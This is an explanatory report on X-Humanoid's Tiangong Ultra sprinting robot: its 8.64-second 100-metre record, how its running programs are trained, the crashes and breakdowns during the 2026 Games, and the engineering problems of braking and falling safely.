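# X-Humanoid's effort to turn Tiangong Ultra's sprinting into reliable real-world work

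## Who is Jack Guo, and what has X-Humanoid set out to do?

Jack Guo is the engineer who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra, a two-legged robot of roughly human size and shape. On 26 August 2026, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. Usain Bolt's men's world record is 9.58 seconds. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, also called X-Humanoid ("the center" from here on), makes Ultra. Guo, who is 34, is also in charge of Tiangong Omni, a smaller robot that raced over 400 metres.

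Baptista (2026) interviewed Guo for the news agency Reuters in *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work*, which was Guo's first interview with foreign media. The story appeared on 10 September, and the photographs in the Arab News copy, *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (2026), are dated 4 September. Describing his next aim, Guo said, "We want to turn high performance into high reliability and high usability."

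Baptista presents this as a harder goal than the record because companies across the industry keep producing impressive demonstrations of humanoid robots but struggle to turn them into useful workers. The conditions of the race support his view. Ultra had to run for less than ten seconds at a time on a prepared track, and its engineers could repair it and load a faster program between heats. A factory robot has to repeat a duller task all day, with nobody from the design team in the building.

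Guo held this view before he had the record. On 24 August, two days before the final, Beijing News (新京报), in *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026), quoted the head of Ultra's development, Guo Yijie (郭宜劼), as saying that turning high performance into high stability and high reliability still needed work. Two days earlier, Beijing Daily (北京日报), in *“天工”家族又添新成员* (2026), identified him as head of the center's "innovation humanoid department" when he presented Omni. None of these reports gives both his English and Chinese names, so identifying Guo Yijie as the Jack Guo in Reuters is an inference from the shared surname, the same two robots, and nearly identical remarks about performance and reliability. The center is unlikely to employ two such men, so this report treats them as the same person.

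His earlier career is harder to trace. In 2021 a Yijie Guo worked at the Beijing research institute of UBTech, a Shenzhen robot maker that is now a large shareholder in the center, so this is probably the same person too. The paper he led there, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *Fast Online Planning for Bipedal Locomotion via Centroidal Model Predictive Gait Synthesis*, describes a method for walking on two legs that starts from a library of walking patterns, computed in advance for different speeds and step times. A thousand times a second, a program predicts where the robot's centre of mass will be when the next foot lands and blends the stored patterns to suit. If the current rhythm would put the foot somewhere it cannot go, the program tries a quicker step, and if no step will work, the robot prepares to fall. Engineers wrote the physics into that controller, whereas Ultra's running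 programs were developed through trial and error in simulation. If this is the same Guo, he has worked with both approaches.

### A shared laboratory that also sells robots

The center dates from November 2023. It is in Yizhuang, a development zone in southeast Beijing that was long home to carmakers and now has a robot sales center and a robot-themed restaurant. The state and private companies fund it, though sources differ slightly on who owns it. Baptista names UBTech, Xiaomi and Baidu. The center's 2025 brochure (北京人形机器人创新中心, 2025) lists UBTech, Jingcheng Machinery Electric, Xiaomi Robotics and Yizhuang Robotics "and others", so Baidu may also be an owner. The Wire China adds the Beijing municipal government.

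UBTech is X-Humanoid's large shareholder and supplies its general manager, according to Zhang (张) (2026) in *百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录*. The manager, Xiong Youjun, co-founded UBTech in 2012 and was also its chief technology officer when The Wire China profiled him. Shen (沈) (2026), in *8.64秒之后，广东人形机器人剑指“10万台”*, credits UBTech with a leading part in Ultra's motion control and engineering. This claim deserves some caution because Shen was writing for a Guangdong newspaper about the rise of Guangdong's robot makers, which include UBTech. Neither reporter gives the size of the shareholding.

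The center aims to solve key technical problems that many robot makers share, according to Pan and Song (潘 and 宋) (2026) in *特写：世界政党媒体代表走进北京人形机器人创新中心*, and to sell robots of its own. It offers the industry two platforms: the Tiangong robots, and Wise KaiWu (慧思开物), its software for planning and movement. The premises suit both aims. Wu (吴) (2026), in *活力中国调研行｜定了，“天工”家族将参加人形机器人运动会*, visited in June and found mock kitchens, bedrooms and shops where staff steer robots through tasks while a system records the angles and torques of the joints. Engineers use the recordings to train the robots' programs. The site also has a small pilot production line, with a section just for joints, to test whether workers can build a prototype repeatedly.

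Many of the buyers so far study robots. Baptista lists universities, research institutes and companies exploring industrial applications. A laboratory can tolerate a robot that sometimes falls, because falls are part of what it studies, but a warehouse can't, so Guo's aim matters to the center's sales as well as its engineering.

### The robots

Ultra, the robot that set the record, began as an experiment in how far humanoid movement could go. The center built a different robot, Tiangong 3.0, for work. Beijing Daily's *“天工3.0”下半年开启规模化量产* (2026) contrasts it with Ultra, the marathon runner, and describes it as "better at working". The center launched Tiangong 3.0 on 10 February 2026 as a full-size general-purpose platform, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026). Tianyi is a separate line, with a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base.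 At the Games the center entered Tianyi's 2.5-TE version in contests set in shops, restaurants, factories, offices and homes.

| Robot | Height and weight | Moves on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra | 1.8 m (older figure), 75 kg | Legs | Running, jumping and other tests of extreme movement |
| Tiangong Omni | 1.35 m | Legs | Software development, data collection, teaching, guiding visitors, performance |
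| Tiangong 2.0 | 1.73 m, 73 kg | Legs | Earlier general-purpose platform |
| Tiangong 3.0 | Full-size | Legs | Factory work, commercial services, and "3D" work (dirty, dangerous or dull) |
| Tianyi 2.0 and 2.5-TE | – | Wheels | Handling objects indoors, such as boxes and shop goods |

Sources disagree on Ultra's weight. Baptista gives 75 kg, while Kuai Keji (快科技), in *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026), still listed 1.8 metres and 55 kg on the day of the final. Most likely the data sheet wasn't updated when the robot changed. Guo told Beijing News that the joints had gained a great deal of torque and speed since last year and that the motors were more powerful. Shen reports that torque at the main joints rose from around 300 newton-metres to 800, and that the robot grew taller. Stronger motors tend to be heavier, but nobody at the center has publicly attributed the extra 20 kg to them.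 If Shen is right about the height, the 1.8-metre figure is also out of date.

### Body, movement control and brain

Engineers at the center divide a robot's software into a "big brain" and a "small brain." The big brain (大脑, the cerebrum) interprets the scene and the instruction and decides what to do. The small brain (小脑, the cerebellum) keeps the robot upright and moves its joints. When Guo talks about getting the body right first, he means the hardware and the small brain.

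In a modern humanoid the small brain is usually a motion-control policy, a trained program that reads the robot's sensors many times a second and sets its joint movements. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026), a study of box-carrying on the center's Tiangong 2.0 Pro, gives an example with numbers. The policy runs 100 times a second and hands the joints their target positions. Simpler controllers then run 500 times a second and set the effort of each motor. In its standard form the rule they follow is

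τ = k_p (q* − q) − k_d q̇

where τ is the torque, q* the target angle of the joint, q its actual angle and q̇ the speed at which it is turning. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, with stiffness k_p. The second, with damping k_d, keeps it from overshooting. A robot running at 10 metres per second would cover 10 centimetres between two decisions of such a policy, and the joint controllers would have made five corrections in the meantime.

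Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rather than writing it line by line. The program tries movements, a scoring rule rewards good results such as staying upright or keeping to a set speed, and an algorithm adjusts the program towards whatever scored well. The trials take place in simulation because a real robot would wreck itself in the early attempts. For the box-carrying policy, the researchers ran 4,096 simulations in parallel on a single graphics card. They randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the policy could not depend on one exact version of the physics, then put it on the real robot with no further training. A separate controller moved the arms, using a depth camera on the head to find the box. Policies do not always transfer so smoothly, and engineers call the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on a physical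 robot the sim-to-real gap.

Tang Jian, the center's chief technology officer, told Cheng (程) (2026), in *具身进化论*, that the usual way to train a robot to move is now to record people running, jumping, dancing or boxing and feed the recordings into reinforcement learning. The resulting movement may stay close to the human one or drift away from it. Omni ended up running with its hands near its face, which nobody had planned and which amused many people online. The algorithm had found that the robot ran faster when it used its arms less and twisted its waist more.

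Tang's account also helps explain what Ultra can pass on to the robots built for work. The big brain transfers fairly well between bodies. The center's XR-1, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements), works on seven of them, including robot arms and wheeled robots. The small brain does not transfer as well. Developers are working on general whole-body controllers, but each robot still has its own controller because engineers have to tune stiffness and damping, the k_p and k_d above, for each one. Engineers therefore cannot simply copy Ultra's running program to Tiangong 3.0, and Tianyi has no legs for it to control. Joint designs and training methods are better candidates for reuse.

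### Guo's comparison with the earliest cars

Guo likens today's humanoids to the earliest cars. He told Baptista that the first step is to make the robots controllable, and the next is to pair reliable bodies with smarter AI that can handle complex tasks on its own. The immediate challenge is to build a body and a movement-control system stable enough for everyday use, while the AI will take longer.

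The comparison with early cars overlooks the cost of an operator. An early car came with a driver, so it was useful as soon as it would start and steer. A humanoid with a dependable body but no judgement also needs someone to control it, so the buyer pays for both the robot and the operator. Guo seems to accept this. In August he told Beijing News that robots could first enter society in a semi-automated form and become more independent as both brains develop. The operator's wage matters less in work that would endanger a person on site, such as emergency rescue, which is one of the uses Guo imagines for Ultra.

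Tang probably has the better argument for putting the body first. He told Cheng that developers are making steady progress on load, stability, reliability and efficiency, which he called "linear" bottlenecks. Generalisation, the ability to cope with unfamiliar tasks and places, is "nonlinear", and nobody knows when the breakthrough will come. A company can therefore plan around steady improvement in the linear bottlenecks, but it would be rash to promise a customer a date for generalisation.

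The center has been working on the brain at the same time. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, it presented Omni and Pelican-Unify, a single model meant to combine understanding, reasoning, planning and action. Beijing Daily names Ju Xiaozhu (鞠笑竹), not Guo, as head of the center's large models. Guo's order of work is best read as a forecast of which results will arrive first and a description of his own department's share of the job.

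## How did Tiangong Ultra run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds?

At the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, Ultra won the 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. Its average speed was 4.65 metres per second, which most healthy adults could beat. Sun (孙) and colleagues (2026) report the time in *机器人中短跑成绩一年内全面超越人类，背后发生了什么？*, as do other Chinese outlets. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) puts the best time of 2025 at "over 12 seconds", which is probably a mistake.

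Four months before those Games, Ultra had finished a half-marathon in Yizhuang in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, or about 2.2 metres per second. Kuai Keji describes that run as autonomous from start to finish. It also lists quick battery changes among the robot's features, so the time doesn't show how far Ultra could go on one charge.

The word "autonomous" was used more loosely in 2025 than it is now. At that year's Games the robots mostly navigated by following the painted lane lines, and many had an operator running alongside, according to Liu (刘) (2026), in *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录*. One robot knocked a person over. In 2026 an operator gave each robot a single command to start, and the robot then ran alone, except in the two obstacle races. The center had also replaced line-following with a system in which Ultra locates itself on a map of the venue and uses that position to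 steer.

### A stronger robot

Guo puts the stronger joints first among the year's changes. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the center, told Sun and colleagues that the joints now have enough torque for a small electric car. The battery has to discharge very quickly to power their motors in a sprint, and Guo said the demand for power had forced manufacturers to make their control boards and power boards more reliable too.

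Liu reports that the center also improved the cooling, changed the layout of the body, and made it lighter and more streamlined. But Ultra appears to have gained weight, which is hard to reconcile with a lighter body unless the engineers trimmed the frame and the new motors added more weight than the trimming saved.

Han's group then tuned the software for each distance. The 100 metres requires quick acceleration, while the 400 and 1,500 metres require running fast through bends. Heat matters more in the longer races because a hot joint behaves slightly differently from the simulated one. Han said a robot that leans steeply into the bend on its first lap may not be able to hold the same lean after three or four.

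### How engineers train a running program

The center has not published a paper on Ultra's race programs, but two papers from autumn 2026 show how engineers build programs of this kind. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which comes partly from the center and includes Tang Jian among its authors, describes training a single policy that lets Tiangong 3.0 walk, run and get up after a fall. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the robot maker Noetix and Tsinghua University, describes a 1.8-metre humanoid that ran 100 metres in 14 seconds.

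Training starts from recordings of people. Fu and colleagues fitted recorded human movements to the robot's proportions, then used a separate program to reproduce them in simulation, because a movement copied directly from a person can bend a robot's joint too far or put its foot down wrongly. Good recordings for sprinting are scarce, as Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SPRINT*. They had only 268 seconds of human movement, including standing, turning and walking, to teach a smaller robot to run at 6 metres per second.

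Fifty times a second, the ReLoco policy receives a set of observations, which are the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of each of 23 joints, the policy's own last output, and the velocity it should reach. It doesn't receive camera images or the robot's true forward speed, which is easy to read in a simulation but hard to measure on a real robot. During training, a second network, called the critic, does receive the true speed. It estimates how well the robot is likely to do from each moment onwards, which helps the algorithm improve the policy. The finished robot doesn't use the critic.

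The policy outputs an action, a set of 23 numbers. Each number shifts a joint's target away from a default pose, and the spring-and-damper rule given earlier turns the target into torque.

Rewards tell the algorithm which actions to encourage. The main one for walking and running in ReLoco depends on how closely the robot's velocity v matches the commanded velocity v*:

r = exp(−4 |v* − v|²)

A perfect match scores 1, a robot that is half a metre per second off scores 0.37, and one that is a full metre per second off scores 0.02. Fu and colleagues combine this score with 19 other terms. Many are penalties for sliding feet, stumbling, high torque or jerky movement. The largest penalty applies when the simulator has to end an attempt early.

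A robot rewarded only for speed may run in ways that look strange and strain the hardware, so both teams add a reward for style. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the robot's movements from the reference recordings. In ReLoco it learns to give the recordings a score D of +1 and the robot −1, and the style reward is proportional to

max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

The robot therefore gets the full style reward when the discriminator scores its movement as it would a recording, and none when the score is −1. Fu and colleagues weight style and task equally while the robot is moving. For the sprinter, Huang and colleagues gave style only a fifth of the total so that it would not override speed.

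Sprinting also made one of the usual training rewards unreliable. Engineers normally reward a robot for turning at the commanded rate, but above about 4 metres per second each stride twists the torso so hard that the measured rate is mostly noise. A policy trained on that reward slows down or stops turning. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded the direction of travel, which changes much more slowly. In simulation at 6.5 metres per second, their robot then turned in a circle with a radius of 24 metres, compared with 147 metres under the usual reward. It also learned to lean into the bend without being instructed to.

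As with the box-carrying policy, the simulator varies the physics. In ReLoco the trunk may be up to 3 kg heavier or lighter than designed, the limbs may have 80 to 120 per cent of their designed mass, and the centre of mass may shift by 3 centimetres. The algorithm also adds noise to the sensor readings. Motors need particular care because they lose torque as they spin faster. For *Booster Lab* (2026), a project on a smaller humanoid, engineers measured that loss on the real motors and set the simulator's torque limits to match.

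Huang and colleagues trained their program in about 15 hours by running 32,768 simulated robots at once on eight graphics cards. They then loaded it onto the robot with no further training, as Fu and colleagues did with theirs. If Ultra's programs take about as long to train, a team can produce a new one overnight. That would explain how Guo's team had a new program to try on the morning of the final, although it failed on the competition track.

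The Noetix robot also helps estimate how much of Ultra's improvement came from its motors. At top speed, the Noetix robot's hips and knees used about 99 per cent of their available torque, and it ran faster in simulation when the researchers relaxed the limit. Its leg motors peak at 330 newton-metres and it weighed 60 kg for the timed sprint, which gives 5.5 newton-metres per kilogram. Ultra had about the same ratio in 2025, based on the roughly 300 newton-metres that Shen reports and the 55 kg on its data sheet. In 2026, with 800 newton-metres and 75 kg, it had nearly 11 newton-metres per kilogram. Better training might therefore have cut the old Ultra's time from 21.5 seconds to about 14, but the rest of the improvement probably needed stronger joints. The comparison is rough because it ignores gearing and joint speed and relies partly on newspaper figures.

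Running that close to the limit leaves little torque for regaining balance. When Huang and colleagues shoved their simulated robot hard at 5.5 metres per second, it recovered every time. At 6.5 metres per second, it recovered from 56 per cent of backward shoves and 72 per cent of sideways ones.

It is uncertain how closely Ultra's training resembles any of this. The center has open-sourced its motion-control framework, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *X-Humanoid Introduces Embodied Tien Kung 3.0*. UBTECH's *Gait Training and Deployment Guide* says that framework, TienKung-Lab, combines style rewards like those above with rewards for a regular stepping rhythm. Ultra's race programs may have been developed from it. The center has not published the programs' reward weights, reference movements, training speeds or range of randomised physics, or explained what made one of the three programs faster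 than another.

### Three rounds, three programs

Baptista reports that Ultra came to the Games with three of these programs. The team had tested one thoroughly, and the other two were faster in theory but less proven. The team used a different program in each round, so it probably used the less proven ones in the later rounds.

| Round | Date | Team | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
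| Preliminary | 22 August | Tianzhuo (天卓) | 9.39 s | 10.65 m/s |
| Semifinal | 25 August | – | 8.86 s | 11.29 m/s |
| Final | 26 August | Tianjiao (天骄) | 8.64 s | 11.57 m/s |

The first race was part of the opening ceremony. Ultra ran against a Unitree robot and Lightning, a humanoid made by the phone company Honor. Lightning led from the start, and Ultra passed it only near the finish (Cao 曹, *机器人运动会百米跑进9秒39，打破博尔特纪录*, 2026). Guo said afterwards that Ultra started and accelerated more slowly than Lightning but had a higher top speed (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final*, 2026). Other Ultras ran 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in later heats, despite mistakes at the start.

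Guo blames the slow start on Ultra's heavy legs. Once the robot passed about 10 metres per second, he told Baptista, it could keep building speed and reel in its rivals. Its top speed can exceed 17 metres per second, far above its average in any of the three races, so it must spend much of the race accelerating. Suppose that in the final it accelerated evenly to a speed v of 17 metres per second and then held it. With a total time T of 8.64 seconds, the time spent accelerating would be

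t = 2(T − 100/v) ≈ 5.5 seconds

and Ultra would have covered about 47 metres by then. The real run was surely less even, and Baptista doesn't tie the top speed to a particular race. But it fits with Guo's memory of the final, in which he relaxed only once the robot had started smoothly and got past 50 metres.

Guo estimated that the team had cut roughly half a second from Ultra's starting response by the semifinal. The robot's time fell by 0.53 seconds between the first race and the semifinal, so nearly all of that improvement could have come from the start. Some of it may have come from the operator who gives the start command, or from the signal, rather than from the robot itself. Nobody has published how the delay divides among the three.

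The semifinal was still close, with Lightning running 8.94 seconds that evening, 0.08 behind Ultra, or less than a metre at that pace. The team then worked on outright speed, and Ultra ran 0.22 seconds faster in the final, where Lightning came third. Ultra reacted more quickly and accelerated late as usual, which made its overtaking more decisive this time.

The three times most likely belong to at least two machines, although Reuters describes one robot getting faster through the week. Cao credits the 9.39 to the team Tianzhuo, while another team, Tianjiao, won the final, according to Xinhua's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026). A third team, Tianxiao (天骁), also had an Ultra in the final. Guo's engineers kept backup machines and struggled with differences between individual robots. More than one copy of the design seems to have run fast, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to manufacture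 it, but the times don't show how long any single copy would last.

### Longer races and the rivalry with Lightning

Ultra also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, after running 39.70 in its heat, IT Home (IT之家) reported in *38.15秒跑完400米，天工队夺得本届人形机器人运动会首金* (2026). The human record is 43.03 seconds. Its three opponents in the final were all Lightnings from different teams, and the closest finished in 39.45 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). In 2025, a Unitree robot won the event in 1 minute 28.03 seconds, ahead of two Ultras.

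Tianzhuo won the 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.64 seconds, more than a minute faster than the human record of 3:26.00. Several robots in that final did not finish. Tianzhuo averaged 10.59 metres per second, slightly faster than Ultra in the 400 metres (10.48), even though the race was almost four times as long. This may be because a slow start lowers the average less over a longer distance. Both speeds are far below the 17 metres per second that Ultra can reach on a straight, so the bends and the need to keep the joints cool probably limited the robots' speed.

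Lightning has the better record over long distances. In April 2026 it won the Beijing humanoid half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, less than a third of Ultra's time the year before and almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. It averaged nearly 7 metres per second. This result may be more relevant than the 100 metres for a robot that has to work a shift, though even the half-marathon lasted less than an hour.

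### Why Bolt's record still stands

Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* points out that the robots' times do not replace human records, because the robots raced in their own categories and under their own conditions. Ultra's engineers could swap one robot for another between rounds. They also didn't need the robot to slow down safely, because there was a crash mat beyond the finish.

Ultra also reached 2.88 metres in a high jump demonstration at the opening ceremony, and several reports compared this with the human record of 2.45 metres. This comparison is even looser, because Javier Sotomayor set that record in 1993 with a run-up, going over the bar backwards, whereas Ultra jumped from a standstill.

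## What broke along the way, and why is stopping so hard?

All three of Ultra's record runs at the Games ended with a crash into a padded wall. After the first, on 22 August, the robot lost its balance just past the finish line and hit the wall hard, Global Times reported. Lightning collapsed after the same race and left on a stretcher, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint*. In the semifinal three days later, the impact knocked Ultra down and a small fire broke out in its torso, according to humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra runs 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in Beijing*. A robot in the other semifinal broke apart. After the final, staff sprayed fallen robots with fire extinguishers and carried almost every runner away on a stretcher, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

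Guo's team also had failures away from the finish line. Parts broke, robots lost their balance, units of the same model behaved differently, and a program that worked in trials failed at the venue. Any of these could happen in a warehouse too, and engineers have fairly standard ways of making each less likely.

### Broken legs and waists

The worst breakages came early in development. "Legs broke, waists broke," Guo told Baptista. He didn't say which components failed or after how many runs.

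Sprinting is hard on legs because both feet are off the ground for much of each stride. Averaged over time, the upward force from the ground must equal the robot's weight, so if the robot touches the ground only half the time, each leg carries on average twice the robot's weight while it is down. For a 75 kg robot that is about 1,500 newtons, and the peaks are higher. Ultra also takes short, quick steps, and needed more than 50 for its first record run, compared with Bolt's 41, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026).

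Thickening the legs is the obvious fix, but it would add weight, and Guo already blames heavy legs for Ultra's slow start. Wang Haihua (王海华), the center's deputy general manager, claimed in Beijing Youth Daily's *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) that the robots balance strength and low weight as well as possible while staying reliable over long periods, but he gave no figures for how long they last. The center also redesigned parts of the torso and waist to cut weight, AsiaOne reports. Earlier robots broke at the waist, among other places, and it is unclear whether the redesign made it stronger as well as lighter.

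If a robot's leg breaks at work, the robot falls, may drop its load, and is out of service until someone fits a new part. Engineers usually guard against this by measuring the loads on a part, flexing samples on a test rig until they crack, and replacing the part in service well before that point. Sprinting 100 metres shows that a leg is strong, but gives little evidence of how long it would last in a factory. A robot that walks at two steps per second for eight hours takes 57,600 steps, about as many as in a thousand sprints. Each step is gentler than in a sprint, but metal can crack under small loads if they repeat often enough.

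### Stumbles and falls

Robots also stumbled and crashed when the team pushed the faster programs harder between races. This was unsurprising because a sprint leaves little torque for regaining balance.

In *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？* (2026), Tang Jian told Hu Shujuan (胡淑娟) of Yicai that a badly controlled robot can also fly off the track on a bend. His team spent a lot of time on the problem, and its robots now lower their bodies in the bends. At a warm-up before the Games, a robot failed to slow for a bend and ran into a padded electrical box, with sparks flying from its waist. Kuai Keji's *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* (2026) doesn't name the robot's maker, so the crash can't be attributed to Ultra.

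A fall at work could injure someone nearby. To prevent falls, engineers leave torque in reserve, train the program with shoves and uneven ground, and teach the robot to take a quick recovery step. Staying upright is easier for working robots because they can move well below their limit. Ultra fell once even during its much slower half-marathon win in April 2025, according to Fortune, but one fall in 21 kilometres is little evidence of how often it would fall at a walk. A warehouse also has loose cables, wet patches and people, none of which were on the track.

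Some falls have more than one cause. Li Delong (李德龙), a motion-control engineer at the robot maker AgiBot, told Hu that mistakes on the obstacle course came from a combination of perception, decisions, movement control and hardware. A robot that trips may have misjudged the height of a step, placed its foot badly, or had a weak ankle motor. Engineers need recordings from the sensors and joints to tell these causes apart, so a robot in a customer's building has to keep them too.

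### Robots of the same model that behave differently

Differences between individual robots troubled Guo before the final. Baptista doesn't describe them, but such differences usually arise because one motor is slightly stronger than another, a gearbox has more play, a sensor is a degree out of alignment, or a joint has worn. Repairs add to the variation, since a robot with a new leg may not move quite as it did when the engineers tuned it the day before.

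This is a nuisance for a racing team but a serious expense for a manufacturer. If an engineer has to adjust the program for every robot, setting up a hundred robots costs nearly a hundred times as much as setting up one. Manufacturers therefore hold parts to tighter tolerances, test each finished machine and calibrate its joints and sensors. They can also train the program to work on a range of bodies, as the center's researchers did for Tiangong 3.0 by varying the simulated masses.

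That training usually reduces performance somewhat. A program that has to suit many slightly different robots can't exploit the exact strengths of one, so a team chasing a record has reason to tailor its program to its best robot. A company with a fleet in warehouses would normally accept a slower program that works on all of them. For this reason alone, Guo's engineers may have to give up some of the speed they have just gained to achieve his "high reliability".

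### The program that failed on the competition track

On the morning of the final, the team tried a newly trained running program that had worked repeatedly in trials, but it did not work on the competition track. They presumably ran the final with an older program.

The program had already run on a real robot, so the trouble arose in moving from one real site to another rather than from simulation to reality. Baptista gives no cause. The track may have been springier or more slippery than the test site, or the team may have tried the program on a different robot. An error in the robot's position on its map of the arena could also have disrupted the program.

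For a customer, the equivalent is a robot that passes its tests at the manufacturer's site and then fails in the customer's warehouse. The remedy is to test on the customer's floor, try an update on one robot before the rest, and keep the old version ready. Guo's team did much of this, though under great pressure. It had a well-tested program in reserve and tried the new one on the actual track. A company that updates robots in fifty buildings can't send its engineers to every floor, so it needs programs that work despite differences between floors.

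### What it took to keep the robots running

The three record runs lasted less than 27 seconds in total, but engineers worked through several nights during the Games, sometimes testing into the next day before returning to the venue. When robots crashed, the teams brought out backups while repair crews worked on the damaged robots.

This effort was reasonable for a competition, and the center had a lot to look after. Wang told Beijing Youth Daily that the center and more than 30 universities, research institutes and industry partners had organised over 60 teams with nearly 200 robots. A robot that technicians can repair overnight also costs its owner less than one that has to go back to the factory. But if a warehouse needed a spare robot and a night crew to keep one robot working, it would be better off hiring a person.

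Zhao Tongyang (赵同阳), founder of the robot maker EngineAI, gives the industry 60 points out of 100 for controlling movement. He told Hu that the missing 40 are for fine work and for operating steadily over long periods. Yicai Global's English version of the story, *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), credits the score to Tang, probably because of an editing mistake.

### Braking from 17 metres per second

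The kinetic energy of a robot of mass m at speed v is ½mv². At its top speed of about 17 metres per second, Ultra therefore carries

½ × 75 × 17² ≈ 10,800 joules

This is roughly 130 times its energy when walking at 1.5 metres per second, and as much as it would gain by falling almost 15 metres.

To stop on its own, the robot must shed this energy without toppling. At a steady deceleration a, stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2a. Stronger motors can raise a only up to a point, because the feet brake by pushing forwards against the ground while most of the robot's mass is higher up and keeps moving. Braking too hard therefore tips the robot forwards, as pulling the front brake too hard tips a cyclist.

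Let h be the height of the centre of mass and d the distance by which the feet land ahead of it. Braking tips the robot forwards with a turning effect of m × a × h. The ground's upward push on the feet turns it back with m × g × d, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The robot stays upright only if the second is at least as large as the first, which gives

a ≤ g × d/h

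If Ultra's feet landed 0.3 metres ahead of its centre of mass, and that centre was 0.9 metres above the ground, the robot could slow by at most 3.3 metres per second every second. From 17 metres per second, it would need about 44 metres and five seconds to stop. The 0.3 and 0.9 metre figures are illustrative, as X-Humanoid has published neither value for Ultra.

| Speed | Example | Energy of a 75 kg robot | Illustrative stopping distance |
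|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | Walking | 84 J | 0.3 m |
| 4.65 m/s | Average in the winning 100 m of 2025 | 810 J | 3.3 m |
| 11.57 m/s | Average in the final of 2026 | 5,000 J | 20 m |
| 17 m/s | Ultra's top speed | 10,800 J | 44 m |

The formula is a simplification, because a running robot is in the air for part of each stride and can brake only while a foot is on the ground. Averaged over several strides, though, the limit is about the same. Swinging the arms or leaning back before braking would help a little.

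The table shows why stopping became a problem so suddenly. Chen Bin (陈斌), who was in charge of athletics at the Games, told Beijing News for *解码机器人赛跑* (2026) that operators could no longer keep up with the robots on foot. Judges instead told operators over an intercom to stop the robots remotely at the finish, and the organisers put mats at the end of the 100-metre track. Even a prompt command did not stop a robot at once. If an operator takes a quarter of a second to react, a robot at top speed covers another four metres.

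Experts and engineers have explained the crashes differently. The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), in *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), says that a sprinting robot leans so far forward that braking suddenly would throw it on its face, so its program puts balance before slowing down. It also says that a robot starts to brake only after its sensors detect the finish line, when the wall is already close. The first point agrees with the calculation above. The second is less convincing for Ultra, which had a map of the arena and could have known where the line was from the start.

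One of the center's developers blamed the venue, telling Hu that the wall was too close to the finish for the robots to slow down, and that in training the team can get them to slow down without falling. This is plausible, since stopping from even the average speed in the final would take around 20 metres under these assumptions, and Baptista describes the run-off as short. But the center has not published any record of a robot stopping from full speed, or of the distance it needed.

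The rules also gave the teams little reason to brake, because a robot's time counted as soon as it crossed the line and hitting the wall did not affect its place. Gao Dawei (高大伟), an engineer with another Ultra team, told Xinhua that the team had chosen a compromise to get the most performance out of the robot (*工程师解密人形机器人百米跑，为啥最后都要“撞墙”*, 2026). AsiaOne reported that in the first record run, Ultra stayed at top speed until it hit the wall.

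The mat protected the spectators better than it did the robots. If a mat gives way by one metre, a robot that hits it at 11.57 metres per second decelerates at nearly seven times the acceleration due to gravity, which is enough to damage joints and batteries. A race organiser can accept that once a day, but in a workplace the robot might hit a shelf or a person instead of a mat.

### Why an emergency stop can knock a robot over

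Most industrial machines have a red button that cuts the power. This works for a robot arm because its base is bolted to the floor and brakes lock its joints when the current stops. A two-legged robot stays up only by constantly correcting its balance, so without power its legs fold and it falls. Locking the joints doesn't help much, since a rigid body that leans keeps tipping. With its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, a stiff robot that starts 3 degrees off vertical would be halfway to the floor in roughly a second.

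The button could therefore endanger the person who pressed it, who may be standing beside a 75 kg machine. A better procedure is to cut the power only after the robot has slowed, widened its stance and knelt or sat down. But this relies on the computer, sensors and motors that may have caused the emergency. Designers need a separate backup controller for such cases. Otherwise, they have to keep people out of the robot's reach, because it will sometimes fall.

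Researchers have worked for more than twenty years on making robots fall with less damage. A Japanese team borrowed from *ukemi*, the judo technique of falling safely, to make a humanoid crouch and land on padded parts of its body. More recent programs learn to fall through reinforcement learning, with penalties for hard impacts and for landing on the head or other fragile parts. Crouching helps because it shortens the fall. A 75 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres gains about 660 joules of kinetic energy. If it first sinks to half that height under control, the impact has half that energy.

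The center's robots can draw on some of this work. The walking method that Yijie Guo published in 2021 had the robot prepare for a fall when no step could keep it upright, and the ReLoco policy lets Tiangong 3.0 get up after a fall. A robot that can do both needs no repair crew unless something breaks. These techniques would help Ultra much less at full speed, because it carries about 16 times the energy of a fall from standing. Tianyi largely avoids the problem because it has a wide wheeled base and can brake its wheels and stay upright with the power off.

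### Guo's three remedies

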